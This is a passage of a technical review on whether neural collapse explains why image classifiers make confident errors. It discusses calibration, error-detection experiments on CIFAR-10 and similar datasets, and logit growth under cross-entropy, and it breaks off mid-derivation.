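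Hong and Ling prove that when classes have unequal sizes, features still collapse within each class, but the angles between class means depend on the class sizes. If the penalties are strong enough, the means of all the small classes merge. In one experiment with a ResNet-18, five classes had 500 images each and five had 100. The means of the small classes merged when $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ reached 0.0033, as the theory predicted. At the shared mean, the five small classes have equal logits, so none can have a confidence above 0.2. A position at a class mean therefore produces certainty only if that mean is well separated from the others.

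The remaining assumptions are about test images, whose features may not reach any class mean. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation on the training set. Test features may also lie off the line between two means, for example among three or more classes, where confidence is lower. Or a feature vector may point towards the wrong class mean but be shorter than it. If it is half as long, the margin is also halved, and confidence in the example is 0.78.

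*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) found that misclassified examples had clearly shorter output vectors than correctly classified ones. Its networks learned to match the direction of word vectors, so the result may not hold for networks trained with cross-entropy on class labels. But it is compatible with features that lie between two class means, which would also be shorter. With ten classes, a feature vector at $t=0.8$ is 0.80 times as long as a class mean, and one at the halfway point is 0.67 times as long.

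### When every test image sits on a class mean

Suppose collapse were complete on the test set, so that the features of every test image coincided with the mean of some class, either the correct one or a wrong one. In the ten-class example, every prediction would then have a confidence of 0.991. Confidence could not separate errors from correct answers, and its AUROC would be 0.5 if ties count as half.

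Average calibration could still be perfect. If 95% of the predictions were correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be $0.991-0.95=0.041$. One temperature removes it:

$$T=\frac{m}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{(K-1)A}{1-A}\right)}=\frac{6.90}{\ln 171}=1.34$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy. Dividing the logits by 1.34 gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, which matches the accuracy. This temperature also minimizes the loss, which would fall from 0.354 to 0.308. In Berta and colleagues' terms, the difference of 0.046 is calibration error. If errors are equally common in every predicted class and equally likely to belong to each of the other classes, the remaining 0.308 is refinement error.

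The lost ranking matters for selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when it is least certain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such a model with an ideal one that ranks all its correct predictions above its errors. An ideal model with 95% accuracy could answer 80% of the inputs without a mistake. After complete collapse, choosing 80% of the inputs by confidence would be no better than choosing at random, so about 5% of the answers would still be wrong.

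Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration which only stretches or compresses the confidence scale does little to close this gap, because it rarely changes how predictions rank by confidence. They also note that one earlier study argued that calibration can make selective classification worse, while another found that temperature scaling can improve it. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder two predictions if their logits form different patterns. After complete collapse, every prediction has the same set of logit values, assigned to different classes, so temperature scaling can't reorder them.

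Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, created the same combination of good calibration and no ranking on purpose. They took a vision transformer with an accuracy of 85.14% on ImageNet and replaced its confidence on every image with one constant, the accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. The other classes shared the rest of the probability equally. On the remaining 40,000 images, the results were:

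| Method | ECE | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9.42% | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59% | 0.57 |
| Constant confidence | 0.18% | 1.45 |

The constant gave by far the lowest ECE but more than doubled the original loss. A fully collapsed network with the same accuracy and 1,000 classes would also have a loss of 1.45 at its best temperature, because it would assign the same probabilities. Someone who checked only ECE and accuracy would miss the problem.

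A milder version occurs when confidence can take only a few values. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) tested histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with one of, for example, ten values. Binning lowered AUROC, which the paper attributes to losing fine distinctions between certain and uncertain predictions.

Clustering that stops short of complete collapse can still leave correct predictions ranked above errors by confidence. Suppose every correct prediction lies 1% of the way from its own class mean towards another, and every error lies 2% of the way from the wrong class mean towards the true one. In the example, the confidences are then 0.9903 for correct predictions and 0.9895 for errors. These look the same to a user, but a threshold between them would separate all the errors from all the correct predictions. Ranking suffers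 when errors and correct predictions overlap in their positions relative to the predicted class mean. Tighter clusters shrink the differences in confidence, but they do not by themselves create that overlap.

Features may also differ in ways that do not affect confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), Shin and Kim calculate that for a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions at any given point leave confidence almost unchanged. They also tested whether distances in feature space could help detect errors. Measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone. The gain was only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the information about position among the classes.

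Shin and Kim therefore removed the 512 directions in which the features varied most and measured how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. Combining this measure with confidence improved error detection, though only slightly where confidence already ranked predictions well. Features can thus still help identify errors that look certain at the output, unless collapse has also removed the variation in the remaining directions.

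## Measuring how tightly errors gather around the predicted class

The free-feature model does not show whether training moves misclassified test images towards the wrong class means. Guo and colleagues tracked this during training in their paper on label smoothing, along with loss, entropy and calibration error. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of the claim that tight clustering causes confident errors.

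### The experiment

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and cut the learning rate at epochs 150 and 350. They did not use data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that usually varies the training images. Like Mukhoti and colleagues, they computed average loss and entropy separately for correctly and incorrectly classified test images. They also measured the within-class spread (NC1) of each group.

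A misclassified image has two class means from which its distance could count, that of its true class and that of the class the network predicts. Guo and colleagues chose the predicted class. Write $\hat y_i$ for the predicted class of image $i$ and $E$ for the set of $n_E$ misclassified images. Their scatter is

$$\Sigma_E=\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{i\in E}(h_i-\mu_{\hat y_i})(h_i-\mu_{\hat y_i})^\top$$

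and it takes the place of $\Sigma_W$ in the formula for NC1. The interpretation requires $\mu_{\hat y_i}$ to be the mean of the whole predicted class, because errors could also gather around a point of their own, far from that mean.

Whether errors appear to cluster more tightly depends on which class mean they are measured from. For example, if the true class mean is at 0 and the wrong one is at 1, two misclassified images at 0.7 and 0.9 have a mean squared distance of 0.05 from the wrong mean and 0.65 from the true one. If training moves the images to 0.9 and 0.95, their mean squared distance from the wrong mean falls to 0.006, while that from the true mean rises to 0.86. Measured around the true class, the errors would appear more scattered even though they had moved closer to the wrong class mean.

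In the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, the spread of errors has a simple geometric meaning. Let $\varepsilon$ again be an image's distance from the predicted class mean as a fraction of the distance between two class means, counting only the directions in which the means differ. If the centred class means have length $r$, the between-class variance is $r^2/(K-1)$ in each of those directions, and the squared distance between two means is $2r^2K/(K-1)$. Substituting both into the formula gives

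$$\mathrm{NC1}_E = 2\,\overline{\varepsilon^2}$$

where the bar denotes the average over the errors. A misclassified image halfway between two means contributes 0.5, and one at a fifth of the distance contributes 0.08. In the ten-class example, confidence on the line between the two means passes 0.9 at $\varepsilon=0.287$. If all errors lay at that distance, their spread would be 0.165. Real errors lie at many distances, and because the formula squares them, a few remote images can keep the average high while most sit close to the wrong mean.

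The curves changed as follows:

| Quantity on test images | Up to epoch 350 | After epoch 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of errors around the predicted class | Falls | Falls |
| Spread of correctly classified images | Falls | Falls |
| Entropy, correct and incorrect | Falls | Falls |
| Loss on errors | No rise | Rises |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | No rise | Rises |
| Overall loss | Falls | Falls |

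Overall test loss rose for the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues, but not in the last row. Errors are a minority of predictions, so a moderate increase in their loss is easy to offset. With an error rate of 10%, an increase of 0.5 in the average loss on errors adds 0.05 to the overall loss. A drop of 0.056 in the average loss on correct predictions cancels this, and so can a small reduction in the number of errors.

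Guo and colleagues took these curves as evidence that excessive collapse causes overconfidence in wrong predictions. They attributed both the falling entropy and the later rise in ECE to this collapse.

### Does the timing fit?

Spread and entropy on errors fell together throughout the run, as the clustering explanation predicts. ECE fits the explanation less clearly, because it began to rise only after the clusters had been tightening for 350 epochs.

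The delay does not refute the claim, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If average confidence grows from 0.80 to 0.90 while accuracy grows from 0.78 to 0.88, the gap stays at 0.02. It widens only when confidence grows faster than accuracy. But the word "excessive" makes the claim hard to test by timing alone. Unless researchers decide in advance how small the spread must be for clustering to count as excessive, a rise in ECE at any epoch would fit the claim.

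The loss on errors is harder to explain. In the free-feature model, at a constant logit scale, an error that moves straight from its true class mean towards the wrong one keeps losing probability on the true class, so its loss rises from 1.70 at $\varepsilon=0.4$ to 4.19 at $\varepsilon=0.2$. In the experiment, the spread of errors shrank for hundreds of epochs without any such rise, so something else must have been happening. For example, the features might have lost scatter in the direction of third classes, which would lower entropy and spread while leaving more probability for the true class.

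Growing logits would also produce this delay. If an error stays at $\varepsilon=0.4$ in the ten-class model while the margin grows from zero, entropy falls the whole time, but the loss first drops from 2.30 to about 1.6 and then climbs, reaching 2.8 at a margin of 13.8. The entropy and loss curves could therefore occur without misclassified features moving any closer to the wrong mean, so the evidence that they do move comes from the spread curve.

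### What else can lower the spread of errors

NC1 is a ratio, so it falls if the class means move apart while the scatter around them stays the same. Suppose that misclassified features lie at $\varepsilon=0.2$ on the line from the predicted class's mean to the true class's mean, and that the margin is 3.45. If the class means double in length while the weight vectors and each error's offset from the predicted class's mean stay the same, $\varepsilon$ halves to 0.1, the spread falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and the margin doubles to 6.90. Confidence on the errors rises from 0.61 to 0.98.

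Yet no feature vector in this example has moved closer to its class mean in absolute terms. The wrong class's lead over the true one grows by 3.45, the same amount as the margin. Relative distance is still the right measure of position, because an error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is deeper inside the wrong class's region than one at 0.2. But NC1 can fall either because clusters contract or because features grow longer, and longer features also raise the logit scale, as Guo and colleagues note. Plotting the numerator and denominator of NC1 separately, in the same units at every epoch, would show which changed.

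A second difficulty is that misclassified features tend to lie close to the predicted class even without clustering, because an image counts as misclassified only when the network places its features on that class's side of the boundary. Suppose misclassified features are spread evenly, with no clustering, along the line from the halfway point to the wrong class mean. Their spread is then 0.17 around the predicted class and 1.17 around the true class, a sevenfold difference. A low value is therefore evidence of clustering only if it is lower than a baseline of this kind.

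Selection of this sort cannot explain a decline over time if it stays constant, but it may vary because the set of errors changes. When training corrects the images just past the boundary, the largest distances drop out of the average, so the measured spread falls even if the features of the remaining errors have not moved.

### Correlation during training

Quantities that change steadily over a training run will correlate with each other whether or not one affects the other. Morosini and colleagues found a case of this with sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves upwards when the weights change. In their small CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between sharpness and test ECE over training was between 0.96 and 0.98 for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and SAM, which steers training towards regions where the loss is flat. The correlation was only 0.15 for AdamW and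 −0.10 for Muon.

SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did, but ECE on the training images followed almost the same course and reached a similar peak. The correlation of 0.98 between sharpness and ECE therefore may not mean that sharpness harms calibration. Morosini and colleagues propose logit margins as a common cause. They prove that the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the smallest margin of the true class under small changes to the image, bounds both sharpness and ECE from above. On test data with confident errors, this bound can be too loose to be informative. If 5% of test images had a margin of −5, the bound on ECE for ten classes would exceed 60, although ECE cannot exceed 1.

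The correlation between the spread of errors and confidence could also come from a shared cause, and the learning rate is an obvious candidate. Both the loss on errors and ECE began to rise after the learning rate was cut at epoch 350. A cut makes the weight updates smaller, which can change the spread, the feature lengths and the margins together. The two cuts divide the run into three phases, so its 800 epochs provide far fewer than 800 independent comparisons.

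A cut alone is not enough to trigger the rise, though, since ECE did not start to climb after the earlier one at epoch 150. Clustering, which had gone further by epoch 350, may also contribute. Repeating the run with the second cut at a different epoch, for example 250 or 500, would help separate the two effects. Clustering would be the more plausible cause if ECE began to rise at about the same spread in every run, but not if the rise followed the cut regardless of spread.

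### Evidence from 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the central measurement, the spread of misclassified test images around their predicted class during training, although two papers from late 2026 come close.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the features of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at three points in training. At epoch 40, the clusters were poorly defined and ECE was the highest of the three. At epoch 60, the clusters were clearer, with low-confidence images near their edges, and ECE reached its minimum. By epoch 200, the clusters were at their most compact, the low-confidence images had almost disappeared, and ECE had risen again. Calibration therefore improved and then worsened as the clusters tightened, which is consistent with the idea that only excessive clustering does harm. However, they compared the clusters visually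 using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving the relative sizes of clusters.

Xie and colleagues also tried to read confidence from the direction of the features alone. For each class they averaged the features, scaled to equal length, into a prototype $\mu_k$, and computed probabilities from the cosine between an image's features and each prototype:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{\cos(h,\mu_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,\mu_j)/\tau}}$$

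The cosine ignores the lengths of the feature vector and the prototypes, so neither length can inflate these probabilities. Their ECE still rose after reaching a minimum at epoch 60. This is the best available sign that worsening calibration involves more than longer vectors.

How much we can conclude from the rise depends on $\tau$, which sets the scale that the cosine removed. If $\tau$ is the same at every epoch, the rise must come from the directions of the features or from accuracy failing to keep pace. If $\tau$ is refitted on the training images, as Xie and colleagues recommend for their calibration method, it can shrink as training features line up with their prototypes, which would reintroduce growing scale.

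Xie and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 images into a certain and an uncertain group, based on the network's confidence at epoch 60, and kept the groups fixed. Average confidence in the uncertain group rose until it nearly matched that of the certain group, and a changing set of images cannot explain the rise. But the groups mix correct and incorrect predictions, and images picked for low confidence at one epoch will tend to score higher later, if only because some were at a temporary low.

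The other paper, *ShiftGuard*, measured distance to the predicted class mean once, at the end of training. Its ResNet-18 made 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Errors were farther from the predicted class mean on average (0.714) than correct predictions (0.558), though the two groups overlapped. On this scale, correctly classified images lie about 1 from their overall average. Distance alone separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. The results come from a single 40-epoch run with data augmentation, and one measurement cannot show whether the errors had been moving closer during training. It does suggest that errors can remain farther from the predicted class mean than correct predictions even when the training loss is close to zero.

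### Separating cause from coincidence

A better test would vary the spread of errors while holding logit scale and accuracy fixed. Researchers could train many networks, each with several random seeds, under settings that produce different degrees of clustering. For example, they could vary the softmax temperature used during training, which *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) links to how far representations collapse. Temperature does not isolate clustering, though, because the logits also grew at high temperature in that paper's ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-100.

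The comparison therefore needs a correction for scale after training. Researchers could multiply each network's logits by a single constant so that the average margin at the training class means is the same for every network, say 6.90. Temperature scaling would be less suitable because it fits the constant to held-out images, including misclassified ones. It would give a higher temperature to a network whose errors lie deep inside wrong clusters, which would partly cancel the effect under study.

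The researchers would then compare the confidence of equally accurate networks on test images that all of them assign to the same wrong class. Suppose these errors lie on the line between the two class means, at $\varepsilon=0.4$ in one network and $\varepsilon=0.2$ in another. Their spreads are then 0.32 and 0.08, and the free-feature model predicts confidences of 0.73 and 0.95. If the difference in confidence disappeared once the margins matched, scale rather than clustering would explain it.

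Spread and feature length do not always change in the usual pattern, so such comparisons are feasible. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) tracked both in a small network trained on MNIST in two phases, the first with cross-entropy alone. The average feature length shrank from about 27 to 1.06 between epoch 10 and the point of collapse in the second phase, while the clusters tightened. The weight vectors can grow to compensate for shorter features, keeping the logits from shrinking, so a comparison would still need to match the margin.

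A check on a single trained network takes less compute. All the network's errors share the same final layer, so differences in weight length cannot explain why it is more confident in some than in others. If clustering matters, errors closer to the predicted class mean should have higher confidence, even among those with feature vectors of similar length. The rank correlation of 0.39 in *ShiftGuard* covers all test images, most of them correctly classified, so it does not measure the relationship among errors alone.

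## Do misclassified inputs land inside the wrong cluster?

The clustering explanation depends on the features of misclassified test images being close to the mean of the wrong class, but training directly shapes only the features of training images.

### Strong and weak test collapse

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give two definitions of collapse on new images. Take a network trained on a set $S$ of $n$ images, and write $h_S^t(x)$ for the features of a new image $x$ after $t$ training steps. The Bayes-optimal class of the image, $y^*(x)$, is the most probable class given what the image shows. Strong test collapse means that there are $K$ distinct points, one for each class, and that a new image almost surely reaches the point of its Bayes-optimal class:

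$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)=\mu_{y^*(x)}$$

Weak test collapse requires only that the image reaches one of the points, which may belong to a wrong class:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K\}$$

Both definitions must hold for every training set size $n$, however small. Only the training time goes to infinity.

Strong test collapse would eliminate nearly all confident errors, since an image could land in a wrong cluster only if its label differed from its most probable class. Hui and colleagues consider strong test collapse impossible in practice, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier.

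Weak test collapse is the extreme case of the clustering explanation, because every misclassified image would have the same features as correctly classified images of the class it was mistaken for. The explanation also requires the $K$ points to coincide with the training class means, where training has pushed confidence up, but the definition of weak test collapse doesn't include this condition.

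Weak collapse is at least possible. Hui and colleagues describe a network with extra layers that replace the features with a list containing a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The predictions stay the same, but every image maps to one of $K$ points. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because the network would have to map a continuous range of images onto only those $K$ points.

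### Scatter in test features

Hui and colleagues measured how close real networks come to either form by dividing the average squared distance of test features from a centre by the average squared distance of the centres from their own mean. For the strong form, the centre is the average test feature vector of the image's true class. For the weak form, it is the nearest of $K$ centres found by k-means, an algorithm that places centres so that the points lie close to them.

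Only the weak measure tests the clustering explanation. Suppose a ten-class network misclassifies 10% of the test images, spread evenly over the wrong classes, and every test image sits exactly on a class mean. The weak measure is then zero, but the strong measure is 0.27 because the misclassified images lie far from the averages of their true classes.

Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network on each of five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10. Each network trained without data augmentation for 80,000 steps of 128 images, which is about 205 passes through the data for CIFAR-10. All the networks reached zero training error.

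For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the spread of the training features approached zero, but neither the strong nor the weak measure did on test images. On the other datasets and networks, test spread also stayed well above training spread and never became negligible. Those comparisons plot only the strong measure, which stays above zero in any network that makes errors. The evidence against weak collapse therefore comes mainly from the ResNet-18, although Hui and colleagues report that the two measures generally behaved alike. Even training spread stayed noticeably above zero in some cases, such as the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

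These averages rule out complete collapse but do not show where the misclassified images lie. Suppose again that 10% of test images are misclassified. In one network, these errors all lie halfway between two class means and every correctly classified image sits exactly on its own class mean, so the clustering explanation would fail. In another, every error sits exactly on a wrong class mean and the correctly classified images lie a sixth of the way towards another class, so the explanation would hold perfectly. The weak measure is 0.056 in both networks.

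Training spread can't stand in for test spread, because the two can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test spread shrank and training spread grew. A VGG-11 network on FashionMNIST gave the same result. They stopped each run at a training loss of $10^{-6}$ and expect that endless training would bring training spread to zero for every set size. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the link between test spread and accuracy, since a network with widely scattered test features would make more mistakes anyway.

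Training set size may explain a disagreement in the literature. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compared the variance of each class with its distance from other classes and found that collapse carries over to test images. Hui and colleagues reply that a collapse must occur at a fixed number of training images, which the earlier work does not show. Both findings can hold if test spread approaches zero only as the training set grows. In that case, a particular network, trained on a fixed number of images, would still have some spread on test images.

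Theory does little to explain where misclassified inputs land. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that a three-layer network trained on squared error can reach both neural collapse on the training data and vanishing test loss when the classes are well separated. But such a network makes almost no test errors, so there are few misclassified inputs to examine.

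### Structure inside a cluster

A cluster can look collapsed and still have internal structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. NC1 and NC2 both indicated collapse into five clusters. Yet images of the same original class remained closer to each other than to images of the other class in the pair, so each cluster contained two smaller ones, which were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

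To find out how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE and, without using the original labels, split each merged class into two groups with k-means. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features to predict the ten groups. Once they matched the groups to the original classes, the classifier was correct on more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

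This result contradicts complete weak collapse in that network. If every test image had landed on one of five points, a classifier could have assigned only one original class to each point, so its accuracy would have been at most 50%. The clusters may still have been very tight, because a linear classifier can magnify tiny differences.

A cluster can have internal structure without lowering the network's confidence. Training a final layer on five labels does not push it to respond to the difference between airplanes and dogs within a merged class. Shin and Kim's error detector relies on such differences. Yang and colleagues did not examine misclassified images separately, so their experiment does not show whether errors occupy recognisable places inside a cluster.

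### Detecting errors by confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well confidence separates errors from correct predictions. Their results for images were:

| Dataset | Test error | Average confidence on errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 0.93 |
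| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

The errors had high confidence, but correct predictions usually had higher confidence. On text tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, far above the 0.5 that complete collapse would produce.

Errors can be hard to pick out even when AUROC is high, because correct predictions far outnumber them. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors was only 43%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Precision here is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong.

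The CIFAR networks trained for only 50 epochs, which may have left their features less collapsed than longer training would have. Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained for 350 epochs, had almost the same CIFAR-10 error rate, but its average confidence on errors was roughly 0.88 or more. Longer training may have moved the features of misclassified inputs deeper into the wrong clusters, but larger logits or the different architecture could also explain the higher confidence.

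Later comparisons confirm that confidence detects misclassifications well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of methods and found that softmax confidence performed best overall. In medical imaging, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence, including scores based on a network's intermediate representations. The AUROC of softmax confidence was above 0.75 on every dataset, which still leaves many errors with higher confidence than some correct predictions.

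*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also suggests that errors are easier to change than correct predictions, since misclassified images tended to lie significantly closer to the decision boundary. However, these are distances between images, and a small change to an image can move its features a long way.

### Detecting errors by feature distance

If errors occupied unusual positions inside the wrong cluster, distance from the predicted class mean might reveal some that confidence misses. To test this, *ShiftGuard* fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability of an error from several signals, using 1,000 separate images, 76 of them misclassified. With confidence and entropy as inputs, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.924. Adding distance lowered this to 0.881. The 95% interval for the drop was 0.035 to 0.049, so the choice of test images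 is unlikely to explain it.

*ShiftGuard* suggests two explanations for the drop. The one that fits better is that most confidences are close together near 1, where small differences still carry information, and a noisy distance term can scramble their order. Adding distance raised the number of errors from 8 to 34 among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, but only from 282 to 286 among the 9,000 most trusted. The other explanation is that distance mostly repeats what confidence already shows, but the two are only moderately correlated, and a redundant signal should leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

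The paper did not test these explanations, and it warns against generalising from a single run. Its simple distance measure also ignores the possibility that a class has several subclusters. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this distance measure and this way of combining signals than against using feature position in general.

More elaborate distances do somewhat better. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of ranking test images so that errors come first, using a score on which 1 is a perfect ranking. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a method based on distances between internal activations scored 0.943, almost the same as ranking by confidence (0.942). Another method, which measures how unusual those activations are, scored only 0.787.

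There is a theoretical reason why confidence is difficult to beat. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to the choice between accepting and rejecting a prediction. The best score for an input $x$ is the ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ is the density of correctly classified inputs at $x$ and $p_w$ is that of misclassified ones. If a network's confidence in each prediction equalled its actual chance of being right, ranking by confidence would give the same order as this ratio, and no feature distance could improve it. Distance can help only where confidence departs from that ideal.

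For such cases, Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by comparing how far an input's features lie from those of correctly classified training images and from those of misclassified ones. But a collapsed network misclassifies few training images. At 99.9% training accuracy, it gets only 50 out of 50,000 wrong, and those may be mislabelled images, which are a poor guide to the mistakes the network makes on new data.

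### Predictions that change between checkpoints

An image that settled deep inside a wrong cluster should keep nearly the same probabilities from one saved version of the network to the next. Liu and colleagues measured how much predictions vary between such versions, called checkpoints. For each test image, they calculated the total variation distance between the final probabilities $p^{(T)}$ and those at an earlier checkpoint $p^{(m)}$,

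$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|p_k^{(m)}-p_k^{(T)}\bigr|$$

and averaged it over up to 30 checkpoints. The distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, misclassified images varied substantially more than correctly classified ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that errors tend to lie in regions where several classes compete.

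Variation is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it does not show where an image lies at any one checkpoint. If an image near a boundary shifts from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance between its predictions is only 0.2. If an image goes from 0.99 confidence in the right class to 0.99 in a wrong one, the distance is 0.98. High variation is compatible with errors that end deep inside a wrong cluster, as long as they arrived there late or moved between clusters. But it is evidence against most errors settling in one wrong cluster early and staying there.

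The checkpoints came from the last 90% of training, so some of the variation probably dates from before the clusters tightened. Liu and colleagues measured collapse only through the angles between the final layer's weight vectors, not through distances from class means. On the ResNet-18, variation alone ranked errors about as well as confidence did, with a score of 0.944 against 0.942. Their full method, which also uses the gap between the two largest final probabilities and selects which checkpoints to include, reached 0.952. The gain was much larger for a transformer trained on film reviews, from 0.725 to 0.844.

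### How many errors lie deep inside

The most useful figures on the position of individual errors come from the 708 errors on 10,000 test images in *ShiftGuard*. The table gives the number of errors that remain after keeping only the most confident predictions, or only those whose features are nearest to the predicted class mean:

| Images kept | Errors, ranked by confidence | Errors, ranked by distance | Errors expected in random order |
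|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 354 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 496 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 566 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 637 |

Only 48 errors (7%) were in the half of the images closest to their predicted class mean. If errors had clustered as tightly as correct predictions, about half of them would have been in that group. Most errors in this network therefore landed only partly inside the wrong cluster, though a small minority were as close to its mean as a typical image.

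The distance may understate how much farther out errors lie than correct predictions, because it counts all 512 features, including variation that hardly affects the logits. If such variation contributes 0.5 to both the average distance of errors (0.714) and that of correct predictions (0.558), removing it would leave 0.51 and 0.25, because perpendicular distances combine as squares. Errors would then lie about twice as far from the predicted class mean as correct predictions. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) found the same ordering on deliberately corrupted ImageNet photographs. Misclassified features were much closer in direction to the predicted class's weight vector than to the true class's, but correctly classified features were closer still to the weight vector of their own class.

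Partial clustering did not prevent high confidence. On the 1,000 images used to fit the regression in *ShiftGuard*, average confidence was 0.981 and accuracy was 92.4%. The 76 errors must therefore have averaged at least 0.75 confidence, even if every correct prediction had a confidence of 1. In the ten-class model with a margin of 6.90, features reach that confidence about six tenths of the way from the true class mean to the wrong one.

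The share of errors that land deep inside a wrong cluster may grow with longer training. This network trained for only 40 epochs, and in Guo and colleagues' 800-epoch run the spread of errors around the predicted class kept falling. No study has counted how many errors reach the centre of a wrong cluster over such a run. Current evidence supports the view that most errors cluster only partially around the wrong class, while a minority land deep inside its cluster. When a partially clustered error has high confidence, that confidence must also depend on how strongly the final layer amplifies a modest lead for the wrong class.

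## Growing logits as a rival explanation

The strongest form of the rival explanation is that growing logits alone produce confident errors. If training keeps multiplying all the logits by a growing number, confidence approaches 1 for every image, including misclassified ones, that does not lie exactly on the boundary between two classes. This happens even if the features don't move, whether they are close to a wrong class mean or far from one.

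To see why training would enlarge the logits, split the vector of logits $z$ into its length $\|z\|$ and its direction $u$, as *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) does. The probability of the true class $y$ is then

$$p_y=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{\|z\|(u_k-u_y)}}$$

If the network classifies an image correctly, $u_k-u_y$ is negative for every other class, so a longer logit vector raises $p_y$ and lowers the loss. If the network misclassifies it, at least one difference is positive, and lengthening the vector eventually drives $p_y$ to zero. Late in training, the network classifies almost every training image correctly, so longer logit vectors keep lowering the loss.

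*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows this directly in small networks that learned modular addition. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their weight updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits without moving the decision boundary.

### Why the weights keep growing

A linear classifier for two classes, with weight vector $w$ and labels $y=\pm1$, has a cross-entropy loss of $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ on each example $x$. If some $w$ separates the training data, then $2w$ separates it too and has a lower loss. So no finite $w$ minimizes the loss on such data, and gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss, lengthens $w$ without limit.

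*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves how fast this happens. When an example has a large margin, both its loss and its pull on the weights are about $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Write $w=g\hat w$, with $\hat w$ scaled so that the closest training examples have a margin of 1. These examples dominate, and the growth of $g$ over training time $t$ follows

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\propto e^{-g},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\approx\log t$$

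By the full theorem, $w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$, where the remainder $\rho$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. Since $\log t$ outgrows the remainder, the direction of $w$ converges to that of $\hat w$, but only at a rate of $1/\log t$. With more than two classes, the weight vector of each class does the same.

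The maximum-margin classifier makes no training errors but usually makes some test errors. Suppose it misclassifies a test example with $y\,\hat w\cdot x=-a$, so that $a$ measures how far the example lies on the wrong side, compared with the distance of the closest training examples on the right side. Leaving out the remainder, its loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{a\log t}\right)=\log\left(1+t^a\right)\approx a\log t$$

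The loss on the error thus grows at the same logarithmic rate as the weights. Confidence in the wrong class is $t^a/(1+t^a)$, which approaches 1:

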